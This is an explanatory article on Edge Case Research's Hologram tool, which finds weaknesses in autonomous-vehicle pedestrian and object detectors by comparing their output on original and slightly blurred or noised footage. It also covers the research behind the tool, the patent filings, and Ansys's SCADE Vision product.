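# Hologram: Edge Case Research's tool for finding perception failures in autonomous vehicles

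## The testing problem and the research that led to Hologram, up to mid-2018

Hologram was a software tool that searched for weaknesses in the perception systems of autonomous vehicles, the sensors and software that work out what is around the vehicle. Edge Case Research, a Pittsburgh company founded in 2014 by Carnegie Mellon engineers Michael Wagner and Philip Koopman, developed it from 2018 onward. The tool is of interest mainly because it worked on ordinary recorded footage, without anyone first labeling by hand what was in each frame. Most public information about Hologram comes from the company and its partners. The research that preceded it was published at academic conferences and is easier to check.

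### What a detector outputs and how engineers check it

Hologram tested the detector, the part of the perception system that marks objects in an image. The detector is a neural network that takes in each camera frame as an array of numbers. According to Ansys (2020), a simulation-software company that by then sold a product containing Hologram, these numbers pass through layers of filters for edges, colours and textures, and the last layer produces a list of objects with a box around each. Each object also has a class, such as "pedestrian" or "stop sign", and a confidence score, usually between 0 and 1.

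The raw list contains many wrong entries, so developers pick a threshold and discard whatever scores below it. For example, a frame might yield three entries for "person": a pedestrian in plain view at 0.9, a mailbox at 0.5, and a second pedestrian half hidden by a parked van at 0.4. A threshold of 0.6 removes the mailbox but also removes the hidden pedestrian, which is a false negative. A threshold of 0.3 keeps both pedestrians but also keeps the mailbox, which is a false positive. No threshold gets all three right, because the mailbox scores higher than the hidden pedestrian. A very low threshold isn't a safe choice either, because a car that brakes for mailboxes annoys its passengers and endangers whoever is driving behind it.

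Counting either kind of error requires labels, also called ground truth, which are boxes that people draw by hand around the real objects. A program compares the detector's boxes with these labels, usually by intersection over union, the area that two boxes share divided by the total area they cover. *Comparing Apples and Oranges* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2017) followed the convention in pedestrian detection that a score of at least 0.5 counts as a correct detection. If the label is 40 pixels wide and 100 tall, a detection of the same size that sits 10 pixels to one side scores 0.6 and passes. At 20 pixels it scores one third and fails. Engineers repeat the count at many thresholds and plot the share of people missed against the number of false positives per image to show the trade-off.

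Ansys estimated that labelling one hour of driving footage takes about 800 hours of human work. It cited no study, and it was selling a product whose main attraction was that it needed no labels, but the figure is plausible. An hour of video at 30 frames a second has 108,000 frames, so 800 hours allows about 27 seconds per frame, which is not long for a street full of cars and people. Because labelling is so slow, developers label only a small part of the petabytes of video that test fleets record, and failures in the rest go unnoticed.

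### Why more miles do not settle the matter

Showing that an autonomous vehicle is safe through road testing alone would take hundreds of millions of miles. Koopman and Wagner (2016), in *Challenges in Autonomous Vehicle Testing and Validation*, worked an example from New York's medallion taxis, which cover about 941 million miles a year and had seven crashes with death or serious injury in 2015, or one per 134 million miles. If crashes occur independently and at a constant rate λ, the chance of seeing none in t miles is e^(−λt). For 95% confidence that the new vehicle is no worse than the taxis, that chance must fall to 5% at the taxis' rate, which takes about three times 134 million, or 401 million miles, without a crash that severe. For 99% confidence, it takes 617 million. Koopman and Wagner called these distances optimistic, and a software change during the test would cast doubt on the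 miles already driven.

Testing has a further problem that even an enormous budget would not solve. In *Software Risk and Autonomy*, a talk at a NASA workshop in October 2018, Koopman supposed that a company had driven a billion test miles, which he put at about 25 round trips on every road in the world, and that its vehicles had met an unsafe surprise once every million miles. The company's position would then depend on how many different kinds of surprise made up that rate.

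If there are 100 kinds of surprise and each turns up once per 100 million miles, the fleet meets one surprise per million miles. In a billion miles of testing it meets each kind about ten times, the engineers fix all 100, and with luck the vehicle is then free of them. If there are instead 100,000 kinds and each turns up once per 100 billion miles, the fleet still meets one surprise per million miles, or about 1,000 during the test. But nearly every one is of a new kind, so the engineers have seen only about 1% of the kinds that exist. After they fix those 1,000, 99,000 remain, and the average distance between surprises has risen only from 1 million miles to 1.01 million.

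Statisticians call the second pattern a heavy tail, meaning that rare events are individually negligible but together make up a large share of the risk. Koopman had no measurements showing that real roads follow this pattern. His numbers were illustrative, and he put a question mark after "heavy tail distribution" on his slide. His June slide deck, *Safety Validation and Edge Case Testing for Autonomous Vehicles* (2018), had already covered the "heavy tail ceiling", along with ways of altering camera images to improve robustness. The real distribution is presumably a mixture of the two cases. A developer could get a rough idea of it from the test log, because the same surprises recur often in the first case and hardly ever in the second.

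Closed test tracks and simulators avoid the danger of testing on public roads, and simulators are much cheaper per mile. Koopman objected that both test only situations somebody has thought of, so they miss edge cases, which are rare situations the developers did not foresee.

Engineers can test conventional software by writing down what the program must do and checking it against each requirement. They can't do this fully for a detector, because nobody can list the rules that make a patch of pixels a pedestrian. The training data therefore become the de facto requirements, as Koopman and Wagner put it, and it is very hard to know whether they are complete. Edge Case Research's *City Infrastructure for Safe Autonomy* (2017), a white paper for the city of Pittsburgh, noted that accuracy scores measure performance on the test data, and that performance on other data may be wildly different.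 In their 2017 paper, Pezzementi and colleagues found evidence of this when they tested three leading pedestrian detectors from urban benchmarks in an orange grove and an apple orchard. The detectors' strong results in the city did not carry over directly.

### From robot software to camera images

Wagner and Koopman came to this problem from robustness testing, in which engineers deliberately give a program bad input to see how it responds. Koopman had led Ballista, a Carnegie Mellon project that began in 1996 and tested operating systems. The researchers kept a dictionary of awkward values, such as null pointers, the largest possible integer, and "not a number" (NaN, the result of an undefined calculation), and passed combinations of them to system functions along with ordinary values. *Robustness Testing of Autonomy Software* (Hutchison, Zizyte and colleagues, 2018) reports that most of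 the 30 systems Ballista tested failed more than 10% of the tests, and that the team found 57 functions that could crash an entire operating system with one bad call.

Hutchison and colleagues, including Wagner and Koopman, described how a team at Carnegie Mellon's National Robotics Engineering Center adapted the idea to robots. The US Department of Defense funded the project, Automated Stress Testing for Autonomy Architectures (ASTAA), with Koopman as principal investigator and Wagner as project manager. A robot cannot be tested with a single isolated function call, because it has to start up and its control loops need a steady stream of feedback. ASTAA therefore intercepted messages between the components of a running robot and altered individual fields, leaving the rest unchanged. A monitor checked for crashes and for breaches of safety rules such as "the vehicle must not move while the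 emergency stop is engaged".

Over five years the team tested 17 robots, vehicles and software libraries in this way. One robot compared its current speed with a limit, and the testers set the current speed to NaN. Comparing NaN with a limit always returns false, so the robot never detected that it was over the limit and sped up indefinitely. Hutchison and colleagues examined more than 150 bugs from 11 of the projects and found that 42% could be triggered by one bad value in one field during otherwise normal operation. Their data did not allow a comparison with conventional testing, so the paper is good evidence that the method finds real defects, but weaker evidence that it does so better than the alternatives.

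Edge Case Research turned ASTAA into its first product, Switchboard, which injected abnormal values into software and hardware interfaces. Ansys reported that the US Army used Switchboard from Edge Case Research's early days and that Lockheed Martin later used it too.

The method needs adapting for perception. A programmer can write a check that rejects NaN as an invalid speed, but a slightly blurred photograph is a valid input, and any fault lies in a network that handles the sharp version well and the blurred one badly. A detector usually does not crash on such an image. It returns a list of detected objects with a person missing, so the tester needs another way to recognise a failure. Koopman led a successor project at the robotics center, Robustness Inside-Out Testing, under which the researchers began to corrupt sensor data and measure how detectors responded.

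### The 2018 experiment on blur and haze

The fullest result of that work before Hologram was an August 2018 conference paper, *Putting Image Manipulations in Context* (Pezzementi, Tabor and colleagues, 2018), whose eight authors included Wagner and Koopman. It measured how far the performance of several of the best person detectors of the time fell when the images got slightly worse. Computer scientists already knew that an attacker could compute a pattern of noise, invisible to people, that makes a network miss a school bus. This paper dealt with perturbations that occur without an attacker, such as those produced by weather or a cheap lens.

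Some of the perturbations were standard image operations, such as Gaussian blur, which smears each pixel over its neighbours by the same amount across the whole picture. This is easy to compute but doesn't quite match what happens outdoors. In real haze, light from an object fades with distance. If half of it survives the first 50 metres, a quarter survives 100, and pale scattered light replaces what is lost. Defocus also depends on distance, because a lens that is sharp at one range is soft at others. Imitating either effect therefore requires knowing how far away each part of the scene is.

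Pezzementi and colleagues used stereo images to estimate the distance to each part of the frame. Two cameras side by side record slightly different pictures, and the nearer an object is, the more its position shifts between the two, so a program can calculate distance from the shift. The researchers used these distances to build two new perturbations, haze that thickens with depth and defocus that varies with it. They called these contextual because they draw on information about the scene beyond the single image.

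The group already had suitable footage in the orchard dataset that Pezzementi and colleagues had released in 2017. Two cameras mounted 20 centimetres apart on the roof of a tractor or pickup truck recorded it at 7.5 frames a second. Its 76,662 labelled images show people standing, crouching, walking or perching on ladders, often partly hidden by leaves, with a mannequin used for falls. The detectors the group ran on it included MS-CNN, a 2016 network that searches for people at several scales and had done very well on city streets. The most striking figures in the 2018 paper came from MS-CNN.

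Those figures use a measure derived from the detector's confidence that it has found a person, which drops when the image gets worse. A drop from 0.9 to 0.3 means little by itself, because one network's 0.3 may be equivalent to another's 0.7. So the authors converted each score into the average number of false positives per image that the system would produce if its threshold were just low enough to detect that person.

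In an example with invented scores, the detector gives the person 0.9 in the clear image, and with the threshold at 0.9 it produces one false positive per 1,000 images. After a little haze is added, the same person scores 0.2. To keep the detection, the engineers must lower the threshold to 0.2, where the detector produces one false positive per image, an increase of three orders of magnitude. At the orchard cameras' 7.5 frames a second, false alarms would go from one about every two minutes to seven or eight every second. No one could run a vehicle with that many false alarms, so the engineers would leave the threshold at 0.9 and the vehicle would miss the person.

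Pezzementi and colleagues found that, in the worst images for MS-CNN, moderate blur or haze raised the false positive rate needed to detect a person by three to five orders of magnitude. The example above is at the mild end of that range. At the other end, a detector that could find a person while producing one false positive per 10,000 images would have to produce ten per image to find the same person after the image was degraded.

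The authors chose the images with the largest change to show how severe the failures can be, so the range does not estimate how often slight haze hides a pedestrian. The images do show that the failures exist and that a human observer might not notice the change that causes them. The authors wrote that performance "drops catastrophically" after barely perceptible alterations, with both the standard and the contextual perturbations. They also found that in some cases they could predict a detector's robustness to the depth-based perturbations without any depth information. In those cases, a tester can reduce costs by using plain blur on video from a single camera.

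The experiment tested detectors from 2018 or earlier, so its results don't measure the performance of the networks in vehicles today. The researchers also needed human-drawn boxes to know when a detector had missed a person, and labels across the dataset to count the false positives at each threshold. A company with thousands of hours of unlabelled fleet video could not have repeated the experiment on that video without first labelling it. To turn the method into a product, Edge Case Research had to replace the labels, and it used the detector's own output on the unaltered footage instead.

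## How Hologram worked: the 2018 pilot and the comparison of two runs

Edge Case Research announced Hologram in April 2018 and at first described it as a generator of test scenarios. By early 2019 the company was describing a simpler procedure, in which Hologram slightly altered recorded video and looked for objects that the detector no longer detected.

### The pilot in downtown Pittsburgh

The April announcement described a pilot with Kaarta, a Pittsburgh company that mapped streets in three dimensions. Kaarta's Stencil device combined a camera with lidar, a sensor that measures distance with laser pulses, and built a 3D model of its surroundings in real time. Edge Case Research used this technology to record downtown Pittsburgh and ran Hologram on the data. Briodagh (2018), in *Edge Case Research and Kaarta Accelerate Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, reported that Hologram made new scenarios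 from road-test data by changing the lighting, the weather and the positions of cars and pedestrians. According to Fierce Electronics' *Collaborators Hit The Gas On Autonomous Vehicle Safety*, it produced a million realistic scenarios for each recorded one.

In Government Technology's *Advanced Software Simulations Are Testing AV ‘Nightmare Scenarios’*, a 2018 reprint from the Tribune-Review, Wagner similarly said that the software took each mile driven and added "everything that a car might see". Five tests were under way with self-driving companies that Wagner would not name. The story appeared a few weeks after an Uber test car killed Elaine Herzberg as she walked a bicycle across a street in Tempe, Arizona. Wagner said work on Hologram had begun long before the crash.

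The pilot's only reported result was that Hologram found cases in the downtown data where leading pedestrian detectors lost track of people crossing the street. Briodagh and Fierce Electronics both reported this in nearly the same words, evidently from the same press release, and neither gave the number of cases, the names of the detectors or the amount of footage. The claim is easy to believe, given how badly MS-CNN did on slightly blurred orchard images, but it doesn't show how often the detectors failed.

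The reports also left out how Hologram moved a pedestrian. To do this in camera footage, software has to erase the person, fill in the background and draw the person again elsewhere at the right size and with a plausible shadow. A big advantage of this method is that nobody has to label the pedestrian's new position by hand, because the software sets it. But the detector may miss the pedestrian only because the drawing is poor. Realistic haze would have been easier to add, because it depends on distances that Kaarta's 3D maps could supply.

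### How the description changed

At the NASA workshop in October 2018, Koopman presented Hologram as a loop. A developer's fleet supplies recorded data. A cluster of computers running Hologram tests the developer's neural network on this data and then trains the network, making it more robust. Koopman called the technology "still in development".

Four months later, Koopman wrote in the abstract of a keynote talk, *Edge Cases and Autonomous Vehicle Safety* (2019), that Hologram "injects modest amounts of noise to cause perception failures". The abstract also mentioned unlabelled video, but not rearranged cars and pedestrians. The trade press described Hologram in the same way in June 2019, when Symonds (2019) reported in *Edge Case Research secures funding to develop AV safety assessment software* that it identified situations in which neural networks fail to detect pedestrians, vehicles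 and other road users.

Nobody at the company explained the change in any of these accounts. It may have been smaller than it looks, since adding fog to a recording and adding noise both involve altering real data and testing again. There was also a practical reason to prefer the simpler method. Plain blur needs no 3D map, and Pezzementi and colleagues had found that it sometimes predicts how a detector will cope with depth-dependent effects.

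Edge Case Research had devised the comparison of two runs by 5 November 2018, the priority date of its patent application on the method. Patent offices use this date to judge whether an invention is new. According to the abstract in the European Patent Office's *Systems and Methods for Evaluating Perception System Quality* (2022), the method takes a pair of sensor data streams, alters at least one of them and runs both through the perception system. Differences between the two resulting lists of detections point to weaknesses. This wording is broader than the product, because it covers any sensor and allows the tester to alter both streams.

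### The comparison step by step

The 2020 Ansys article and an EE Times interview with Koopman by the journalist Junko Yoshida explain how this worked in the product. MfgRobots' *Unlocking AI Value with Unlabeled Data* republished the interview in reworded form, so its details are less reliable than a direct quotation.

The tester first does a baseline run, passing raw footage through a detector that its developers consider adequately trained. For each frame x, the detector D produces a list of detections D(x).

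The software then alters the same footage very slightly, for example by blurring or sharpening it, according to Ansys, or by adding noise, according to MfgRobots. The perturbation, T, must leave everything in the altered frame, T(x), recognisable to a person. The same detector then processes the altered footage, and this perturbed run produces a second list, D(T(x)).

Hologram didn't need the labels that an ordinary test compares with D(x), because it compared D(x) with D(T(x)) instead. This required running the footage through the detector a second time, which takes computer time but almost no human time.

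Before comparing two detections, the software has to establish that they refer to the same object. Neither account gives the rule for this, but the obvious one is to pair detections of the same class whose boxes overlap enough, as engineers do when they compare detections with labels. Blur and noise leave every object where it was, so the two boxes for a pedestrian should nearly coincide. If T moves the image, say 30 pixels to the right, the tester must first move the baseline boxes by the same amount. *Demonstrating Affine Transformations*, a demonstration from the open-source toolkit NRTK, covers shifted, rotated and cropped images, and likewise uses the detections on the unaltered image as "ground truth".

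The last step is to flag the large disagreements. Any change to the pixels moves the scores a little, so Ansys described small disturbances as normal. It called larger ones weak detections and interpreted them as signs that the network was making a best guess. Objects that the detector missed entirely counted as false negatives.

The following example uses invented scores. A pedestrian is crossing the street during six consecutive frames, which last a fifth of a second at 30 frames per second. The detector reports a person if the score is at least 0.5. The tester calls a detection weak if the perturbation lowers its score by more than 0.2 but leaves it above the threshold.

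| Frame | Baseline score | Perturbed score | Drop | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.91 | 0.88 | 0.03 | Stable detection |
| 2 | 0.89 | 0.84 | 0.05 | Stable detection |
| 3 | 0.86 | 0.58 | 0.28 | Weak detection |
| 4 | 0.81 | 0.34 | 0.47 | Miss in the perturbed run |
| 5 | 0.42 | 0.21 | 0.21 | Miss in both runs |
| 6 | 0.87 | 0.83 | 0.04 | Stable detection |

In frame 3 of the baseline run, the pedestrian scores 0.86, which looks fine on its own, but the perturbed run shows that this score is fragile. In frame 4 a slight blur makes the detector miss the pedestrian, and in frame 5 it misses the pedestrian even without blur. Ansys claimed that real sequences tend to follow this pattern and that weak detections predict actual failures. The numbers above only illustrate that claim and are not evidence for it.

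### How the software can find a miss without labels

The example contains two ways to identify a false negative when nobody has labelled the object that the detector missed.

In frame 4, the detector found a pedestrian in the baseline run. Blurring the image does not change the scene, so the pedestrian is presumably still there in the perturbed frame. Conversely, sharpening a frame may let the detector find a person it missed in the original. This second kind of miss is more valuable to find because it occurred on footage exactly as the camera recorded it.

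Neither run detects the pedestrian in frame 5, so the evidence has to come from neighbouring frames. If the centre of the pedestrian's box is 400 pixels from the left edge in frame 4 and 408 in frame 6, the pedestrian should be at about 404 in frame 5, because people don't disappear for a thirtieth of a second. The inference gets weaker as the gap gets longer, since a pedestrian can walk behind a van in two seconds.

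Ansys evidently meant something like this when it wrote that the tool looked at detections "in the past and in the future". Its example was a detector that handles an object inconsistently when the object enters the scene but steadily afterwards. A developer who looked only at the later frames would miss the inconsistency.

Ansys did not say, however, how the software combined the two kinds of evidence, or whether a "false negative" was a miss in the baseline run or in the perturbed run. The difference matters for safety because only a miss in the baseline run is a failure on a real image. The images in the perturbed run were altered, though a dirtier lens might have produced something close to them.

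The company did not disclose how Hologram picked out the most critical anomalies. According to MfgRobots, Koopman called the engineering and algorithms behind this selection Hologram's "secret sauces". A competent programmer could reproduce the basic comparison in a few days, so much of the product's commercial value must have come from the selection.

If each of the 108,000 frames in an hour of video contains ten objects, the software has about a million pairs of detections to compare. If it flags 1% of them and a reviewer spends 30 seconds on each flag, the review takes about 90 hours. That is far less than the 800 hours Ansys gave for labelling an hour of footage, but still too long for a fleet that records all day. The software therefore has to group flags that concern the same object and put the serious ones first.

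Flagged scenes still need labels before they can improve the detector. *Automated Identification of Training Data Candidates for Perception Systems*, a later Edge Case Research patent application by Doonan, Myers and colleagues, including Koopman, describes how this works. The software finds weaknesses, isolates the scenes that contain them and sends those scenes for relabelling. The developer then retrains the detector on the relabelled scenes. The developer repeats this cycle until new labels bring no meaningful improvement, and then redesigns the perception system. Hologram therefore let developers choose which frames were worth labelling.

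### The patent applications

The company's 2018 patent application led to filings in Europe, Japan and the United States. Japan published a granted patent in May 2023. TREA, a patent database whose list of Koopman's patents runs to at least July 2024, shows the US version only as an application.

The European search report of August 2022 classed two earlier papers as each counting on its own against the invention's novelty or inventiveness. One was about defending neural networks against adversarial images, and the other about tracking every honey bee in a colony. A search report is not a final decision, and the European record lists no grant.

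The later application on retraining has also met resistance. On 26 February 2026, a US examiner rejected the claims under consideration, according to a decision reproduced by Prosecution Insights (2026), a site that tracks patent cases. The examiner concluded that most of them matched an earlier application on video analysis. One claim covered creating an altered dataset and comparing its results with those of the original. The examiner considered this obvious from the video-analysis application combined with another earlier one, which used noise in simulation. The rejection was not final, so the company could still amend the claims or argue against it.

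This suggests that running data through a network twice and comparing the results was not entirely new, which fits with Koopman's emphasis on the proprietary selection. None of this bears on whether the method finds real defects.

### Failures that the company and its partners reported

In the October 2018 talk, Koopman followed the slide on Hologram's loop with one headed "Context-Dependent Perception Failures", meaning failures that depend on an object's surroundings as well as the object itself. A detector missed one person standing next to a light pole and another in front of a dark vehicle. It also mistook a lane marking for an object and missed a real bicyclist.

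The light pole is an example of a triggering condition, a feature of the scene that exposes a weakness. A person and a pole are both tall and narrow, and their outlines merge when they are side by side. A detector that relies on outlines might give the person a low score, and a little blur would lower it further. This explanation is plausible, but Koopman's slides contain no test of it.

Ansys also described a stop sign whose detection repeatedly weakened, disappeared and came back, in several scenes. It suggested that glare, low contrast or a noisy background such as leaves might be the cause. A repeated failure is more useful to a developer than a single one, because the developer can collect other images of stop signs in front of trees and check whether the detector has trouble with those too.

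In its article, Ansys described a detector that had been finding pedestrians correctly along a city street but missed a construction worker in a neon yellow vest. Ansys explained that the training data contained no such vests, so clothing meant to make the worker easier to see made the worker harder to detect. Ansys did not name the detector or say that Hologram had found the failure.

All these examples are anecdotes. To establish that light poles cause misses, a tester would have to compare how often the detector misses people beside poles with how often it misses similar people elsewhere. If the rates were 30% and 5%, there would be good reason to suspect that poles contribute. If both were 5%, the slide would show an ordinary miss that happened to occur near a pole. Neither Koopman nor Ansys gave such counts with the examples.

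Even good counts might not have applied to the detectors in commercial vehicles. According to MfgRobots, Koopman cautioned that the public datasets used with Hologram were restricted to research. He said that for a meaningful analysis, a tester should pair the data with the perception software that produced them.

### What a disagreement proves and what escapes the method

If a perturbation T is slight enough to leave the scene x recognisable, the correct answer for x is also correct for T(x). So when D(x) contains a person and D(T(x)) does not, at least one of the two results must be wrong, and no label is needed to detect the error.

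When the two runs disagree, the perturbed run may be the correct one. Suppose the perception system mistakes a mailbox for a person with a score of 0.55, and the score drops to 0.35 after blurring. With the threshold at 0.5, Hologram flags a lost pedestrian, even though the perturbed run was right that there was no pedestrian. The flag is still useful because it exposes a false positive, but a human has to look at the frame to find that out.

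Agreement between the runs proves much less, because the detector can make the same mistake in both. If the worker in the yellow vest scores 0.6 in some frames and 0.3 in others, the comparison will probably flag the scene. If the worker scores 0.05 in every frame, blurred or not, neither run detects the worker and no neighbouring frame contains a detection to fill the gap, so the software has nothing to flag. This second failure is worse, because a vehicle whose detector flickers will usually see the worker at some point.

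Comparing two runs also misses errors that the network makes with high confidence. In *Perception Metrics (Metrics Episode 9)* (2020), Koopman described a bias that arises when developers in the northeastern United States collect their data in cool weather. Nobody in the footage wears shorts, so the network learns that brown things sticking out of the ground with green on top are bushes or trees. In summer, it may classify a person in shorts and a green shirt as a bush or tree. If its confidence is high, a slight blur doesn't change the classification, so the two runs agree and the comparison doesn't reveal the error.

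A stronger perturbation might expose such errors, but it soon blurs the image so much that a human can't tell whether it contains a person. A disagreement between the runs then no longer proves that the detector made a mistake. The choice of perturbation also limits what the tester can find, since blur won't necessarily reveal a weakness that appears only in rain or when the sun is low.

A flagged miss may not matter if the vehicle sees the object in most other frames. Vehicles track objects from one frame to the next, so a pedestrian detected in nine frames out of ten may cause no difficulty. Koopman accepted this where misses are rare and random, but warned that they may cluster around certain objects or surroundings, in which case tracking hides the problem until there are too many misses in a row for it to compensate. Comparing the two runs can help reveal these clusters if the tester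 looks for them and does not merely count flags.

Finding the errors that both runs share requires information from outside the camera's detector. Labels on a random sample of frames would reveal some of these errors, including people the detector misses in both runs. A second sensor can help without labels, since lidar may register a solid object where the camera's detector reports nothing. Koopman recommended counting each sensor's misses separately because a vehicle that avoids a pedestrian thanks to its lidar may still have a camera system that cannot detect that kind of pedestrian.

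## Investors, customers and the Ansys product, 2019 to 2026

In June 2019, Edge Case Research raised $7 million in a seed round to develop Hologram. Symonds reported that Ansys led the round with Chris Urmson, co-founder and chief executive of the self-driving company Aurora. The other investors were Lockheed Martin Ventures, Liberty Mutual Strategic Ventures, Trucks VC and Blue Tree Allied Angels. Urmson and Matt Zack, an Ansys vice president, joined Edge Case Research's board.

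Ansys soon became the product's seller as well. On 3 September, Ansys (2019) announced an OEM agreement to make Hologram a component of its simulation software for autonomous vehicles. A week later, Ratchet+Wrench's *ANSYS 2019 R3 Expands Autonomous Vehicles Solution* (2019) reported the launch of the resulting product, SCADE Vision. It joined SCADE, Ansys's tools for developing the software that runs inside aircraft, trains and cars.

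In 2018 Edge Case Research presented Hologram as a generator of new scenarios, but Ansys offered other software for that purpose. In a blog post, Ansys (2020) recommended using SCADE Vision to search recorded footage and using the driving simulator VRXPERIENCE to create scenes too dangerous or rare to film.

### Who used it

The list of investors doesn't show who used Hologram. Urmson praised the Edge Case team in the funding announcement but did not say that Aurora had used the tool. Lockheed Martin had worked with Edge Case on Switchboard, an earlier product that tests ordinary software. Liberty Mutual is an insurer and presumably had no detector of its own to test.

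BMW is the closest thing to a named customer. In the September announcement, Eric Bantegnie, a vice president at Ansys, said that "underlying capabilities" of the Edge Case platform had gone into Ansys's collaboration with BMW. This could mean that BMW's engineers ran Hologram on their own footage, or that Ansys had put some of the same technology into tools it was developing with BMW but that nobody at BMW had used yet. The statement came from Ansys, the seller, and mentioned no detector, vehicle or result.

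US government agencies paid the company for related research. Inknowvation's *Edge Case Research LLC*, a profile in a database of small-business research awards, lists $124,999 from NASA in 2020 for work on visual perception in space robots. It also lists $74,842 from the Air Force in 2023 for work on how aircraft detect and avoid objects. Neither project title mentions Hologram.

No company appears to have said publicly that it used Hologram or SCADE Vision on its own vehicles. Two resellers, one in Hungary and one in India, advertised SCADE Vision, but their web pages don't show that anyone bought it. The remaining evidence of outside use is the 2018 pilot with Kaarta and that year's tests with five unnamed self-driving companies. Vehicle developers often keep their test tools confidential, so there may well have been customers, but without a named user there is no independent account of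 how well the tool worked.

### What an analyst did with the results

Ansys described the analyst's work in SCADE Vision in some detail, using the example of a stop sign in front of leafy trees. The numbers here are invented.

A test car approaches a stop sign for four seconds, or 120 frames of video. SCADE Vision charts the trip frame by frame, with grey bars marking the detections in the baseline run. The bars are grey up to frame 29, orange from frame 30 to 50, where the detections are weak, and red from frame 51 to 56, where the software reports false negatives. They are then grey again until the car stops.

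The analyst opens the frames behind the coloured bars. The boxes around objects use the same colours as the bars, except that an undisturbed detection has a green box. The sign's box is green throughout the second half of the approach, so the analyst has to look back through the earlier frames to learn that the detector had trouble when the sign was further away.

Six red frames last a fifth of a second and would probably do no harm. Over two seconds of red frames, a car travelling at 50 km/h would cover about 28 metres, which could mean braking hard instead of stopping normally.

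The analyst then looks for a cause. A maple tree fills the background in the orange and red frames, while in the later ones the sign stands out against a wall. The analyst tags the object with "leaves behind sign" as a suspected triggering condition, and gives the same tag to other flagged signs with leaves behind them. *ANSYS SCADE Vision*, a page by the Indian reseller Mistral Solutions, says the software itself identifies and categorises these root causes. Ansys's account, in which a person adds the tags, is easier to believe, because comparing two lists of detections gives no information about leaves.

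Tags on flagged signs alone can't establish the cause, since most stop signs in a leafy suburb have trees behind them. The analyst goes back to the unlabelled footage and checks how the detector handles other stop signs in front of trees, a step that Ansys called scenario testing. For example, the detector might be weak on 26 of 200 signs with leaves behind them (13%) and 15 of 300 signs with plain backgrounds (5%). Koopman's light-pole example lacked counts like these. Shade could still be the cause, because signs near trees are often in shadow. To separate the two, the analyst could use VRXPERIENCE with optiSLang, another Ansys program, which according to Ansys can automate tests over a very large number of scenario variants. The analyst would keep the sign and the light the same and change only the background.

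The counts then go into an analysis of the safety of the intended functionality (SOTIF), the branch of automotive safety that covers hazards that arise when no component has broken. Here the camera and the computer are working as designed, and the danger comes from a weakness in the detector combined with leaves in the background. If one stop sign in ten has leaves behind it, and the detector misses one in 200 of those for long enough to matter, the vehicle will dangerously miss one stop sign in 2,000. At 20 stop signs a day, that is once every 100 days per vehicle. A developer would find this unacceptable in a fleet of any size unless another part of the system, such as a map of known stop signs, made up for the miss.

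The miss rate in this calculation has to come from the original footage, so the analyst leaves out red bars that appear only in the perturbed run.

Finally, the analyst can record and track the triggering condition in Ansys medini analyze, a safety analysis program. If a later version of the detector still has trouble with leaves, the team will know that the problem isn't new.

### Retraining and the second patent application

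The developer can also label the stop-sign scenes and retrain the detector on them. In August 2022, Edge Case Research filed a US patent application that covers this cycle.

The US examiner's non-final rejection of 26 February 2026, which Prosecution Insights reproduces, relies mainly on a 2017 patent application by an inventor named Mishra. In Mishra's system, human analysts correct a program that classifies objects in video, and the program then trains on their corrections.

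The claim closest to Hologram covers comparing results from original and altered data. The examiner considered it obvious from Mishra's application combined with a 2019 application by an inventor named Farabet. The passages cited from Farabet describe noise in simulated GPS readings, a comparison of two streams of vehicle data, and processor cores that check each other's output. None of them describes running the same camera footage through a detector with and without noise. The examiner combined the two applications on the grounds that altered data helps a model generalise. That is a reason to train on such data, but not obviously a reason to compare results on it. The company could use both points to dispute the examiner's finding.

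The examiner also objected to a claim on filtering the results for weaknesses "of engineering interest". He or she found the phrase subjective and the application lacking a standard for applying it. The filtering resembles the selection of critical anomalies that Koopman had treated as a trade secret, so the company may have been reluctant to describe it in detail.

According to Prosecution Insights, this examiner allowed 410 of 522 resolved cases, so a first rejection is weak evidence about the final outcome. The site's page, last updated on 19 April 2026, listed no later step.

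### The claim of a 30-fold speed-up

Ansys claimed that SCADE Vision finds detection problems 30 times faster than manual data analysis. The Hungarian reseller eCon Engineering repeats the figure on its *SCADE Vision* page as "Finds Edge Cases 30X Faster". Neither company named the detector or gave the amount of footage, the number of analysts or the number of problems found.

Ansys also did not say what the manual analysts did, which greatly affects what the 30-fold speed-up means. If they labelled every frame, which Ansys says takes 800 hours per hour of footage, the tool would cut the work to about 27 hours. That is plausible for a tool that picks out a small share of the frames for review. If they watched the video at normal speed and noted mistakes as they went, the tool would cut one hour to two minutes, leaving almost no time to review what it flagged.

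A faster search may find fewer failures. For example, if analysts working manually find 60 failures in 300 hours (one every five hours), and analysts using the software find 20 in 3 hours and 20 minutes (one every ten minutes), the software is 30 times faster per failure but finds a third as many. A developer might still prefer the software, but would want to know about the other 40 failures.

A tester needs labels to find out how many failures the software misses. Suppose a company cuts ten hours of footage into 10,000 clips and SCADE Vision flags 500. Reviewers watch all 500 and confirm that the detector missed something on the original footage in 400 of them. So 80% of the flags are real, and the reviewers waste little time on false alarms. But they have not watched the other 9,500 clips, which could contain no failures or thousands without changing the 80%.

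The tester therefore has people label 950 randomly chosen unflagged clips. If 19 contain a failure, the rate is 2%, which suggests about 190 failures among all the unflagged clips.

| Clips | Number | Clips with a real failure | Source of the count |
|---|---|---|---|
| Flagged | 500 | 400 | Reviewers watch every clip |
| Not flagged | 9,500 | About 190 | Estimate from 950 labelled clips |

In that case, the software has found 400 of about 590 failures, or 68%. If the sample had contained 95 failures instead of 19, the estimate for the unflagged clips would be 950, and the software would have found 30% of the total.

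With 19 failures in the sample of 950 clips, the true number among the unflagged clips is probably between about 120 and 300, which puts the software's share between 57% and 77%. Labelling the sample's 57 minutes of video would take about 760 hours at Ansys's rate. Reviewers could do it faster if they only noted what the detector had missed and drew no boxes around the rest. Either way, this is a modest amount of work for a company that intends to rely on the tool for safety, and it would have been for Ansys too.

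According to Ansys's product page, the second run, on the altered footage, takes place when the scene contains detected objects of interest, such as pedestrians or cars. If a pedestrian crosses an otherwise empty street and the detector never reports anyone, the software may not do the second run. A sample of unflagged clips chosen for checking should therefore include plenty in which the detector reported nothing.

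### Whether the product is still on sale

Search engines still listed Ansys's product page for SCADE Vision in late 2025, but more recent material from Ansys, now part of the chip-design software company Synopsys, leaves the product out. *Advancing Embedded Software With 2026 R1 SCADE and Scade One Solutions* (Carter, 2026) covers new features in several SCADE products in the March 2026 release but does not mention SCADE Vision. *組込みソフトウェア開発*, Ansys's Japanese overview of its embedded software for the same release, doesn't mention it either, although the overview has an entry on software for autonomous vehicles.

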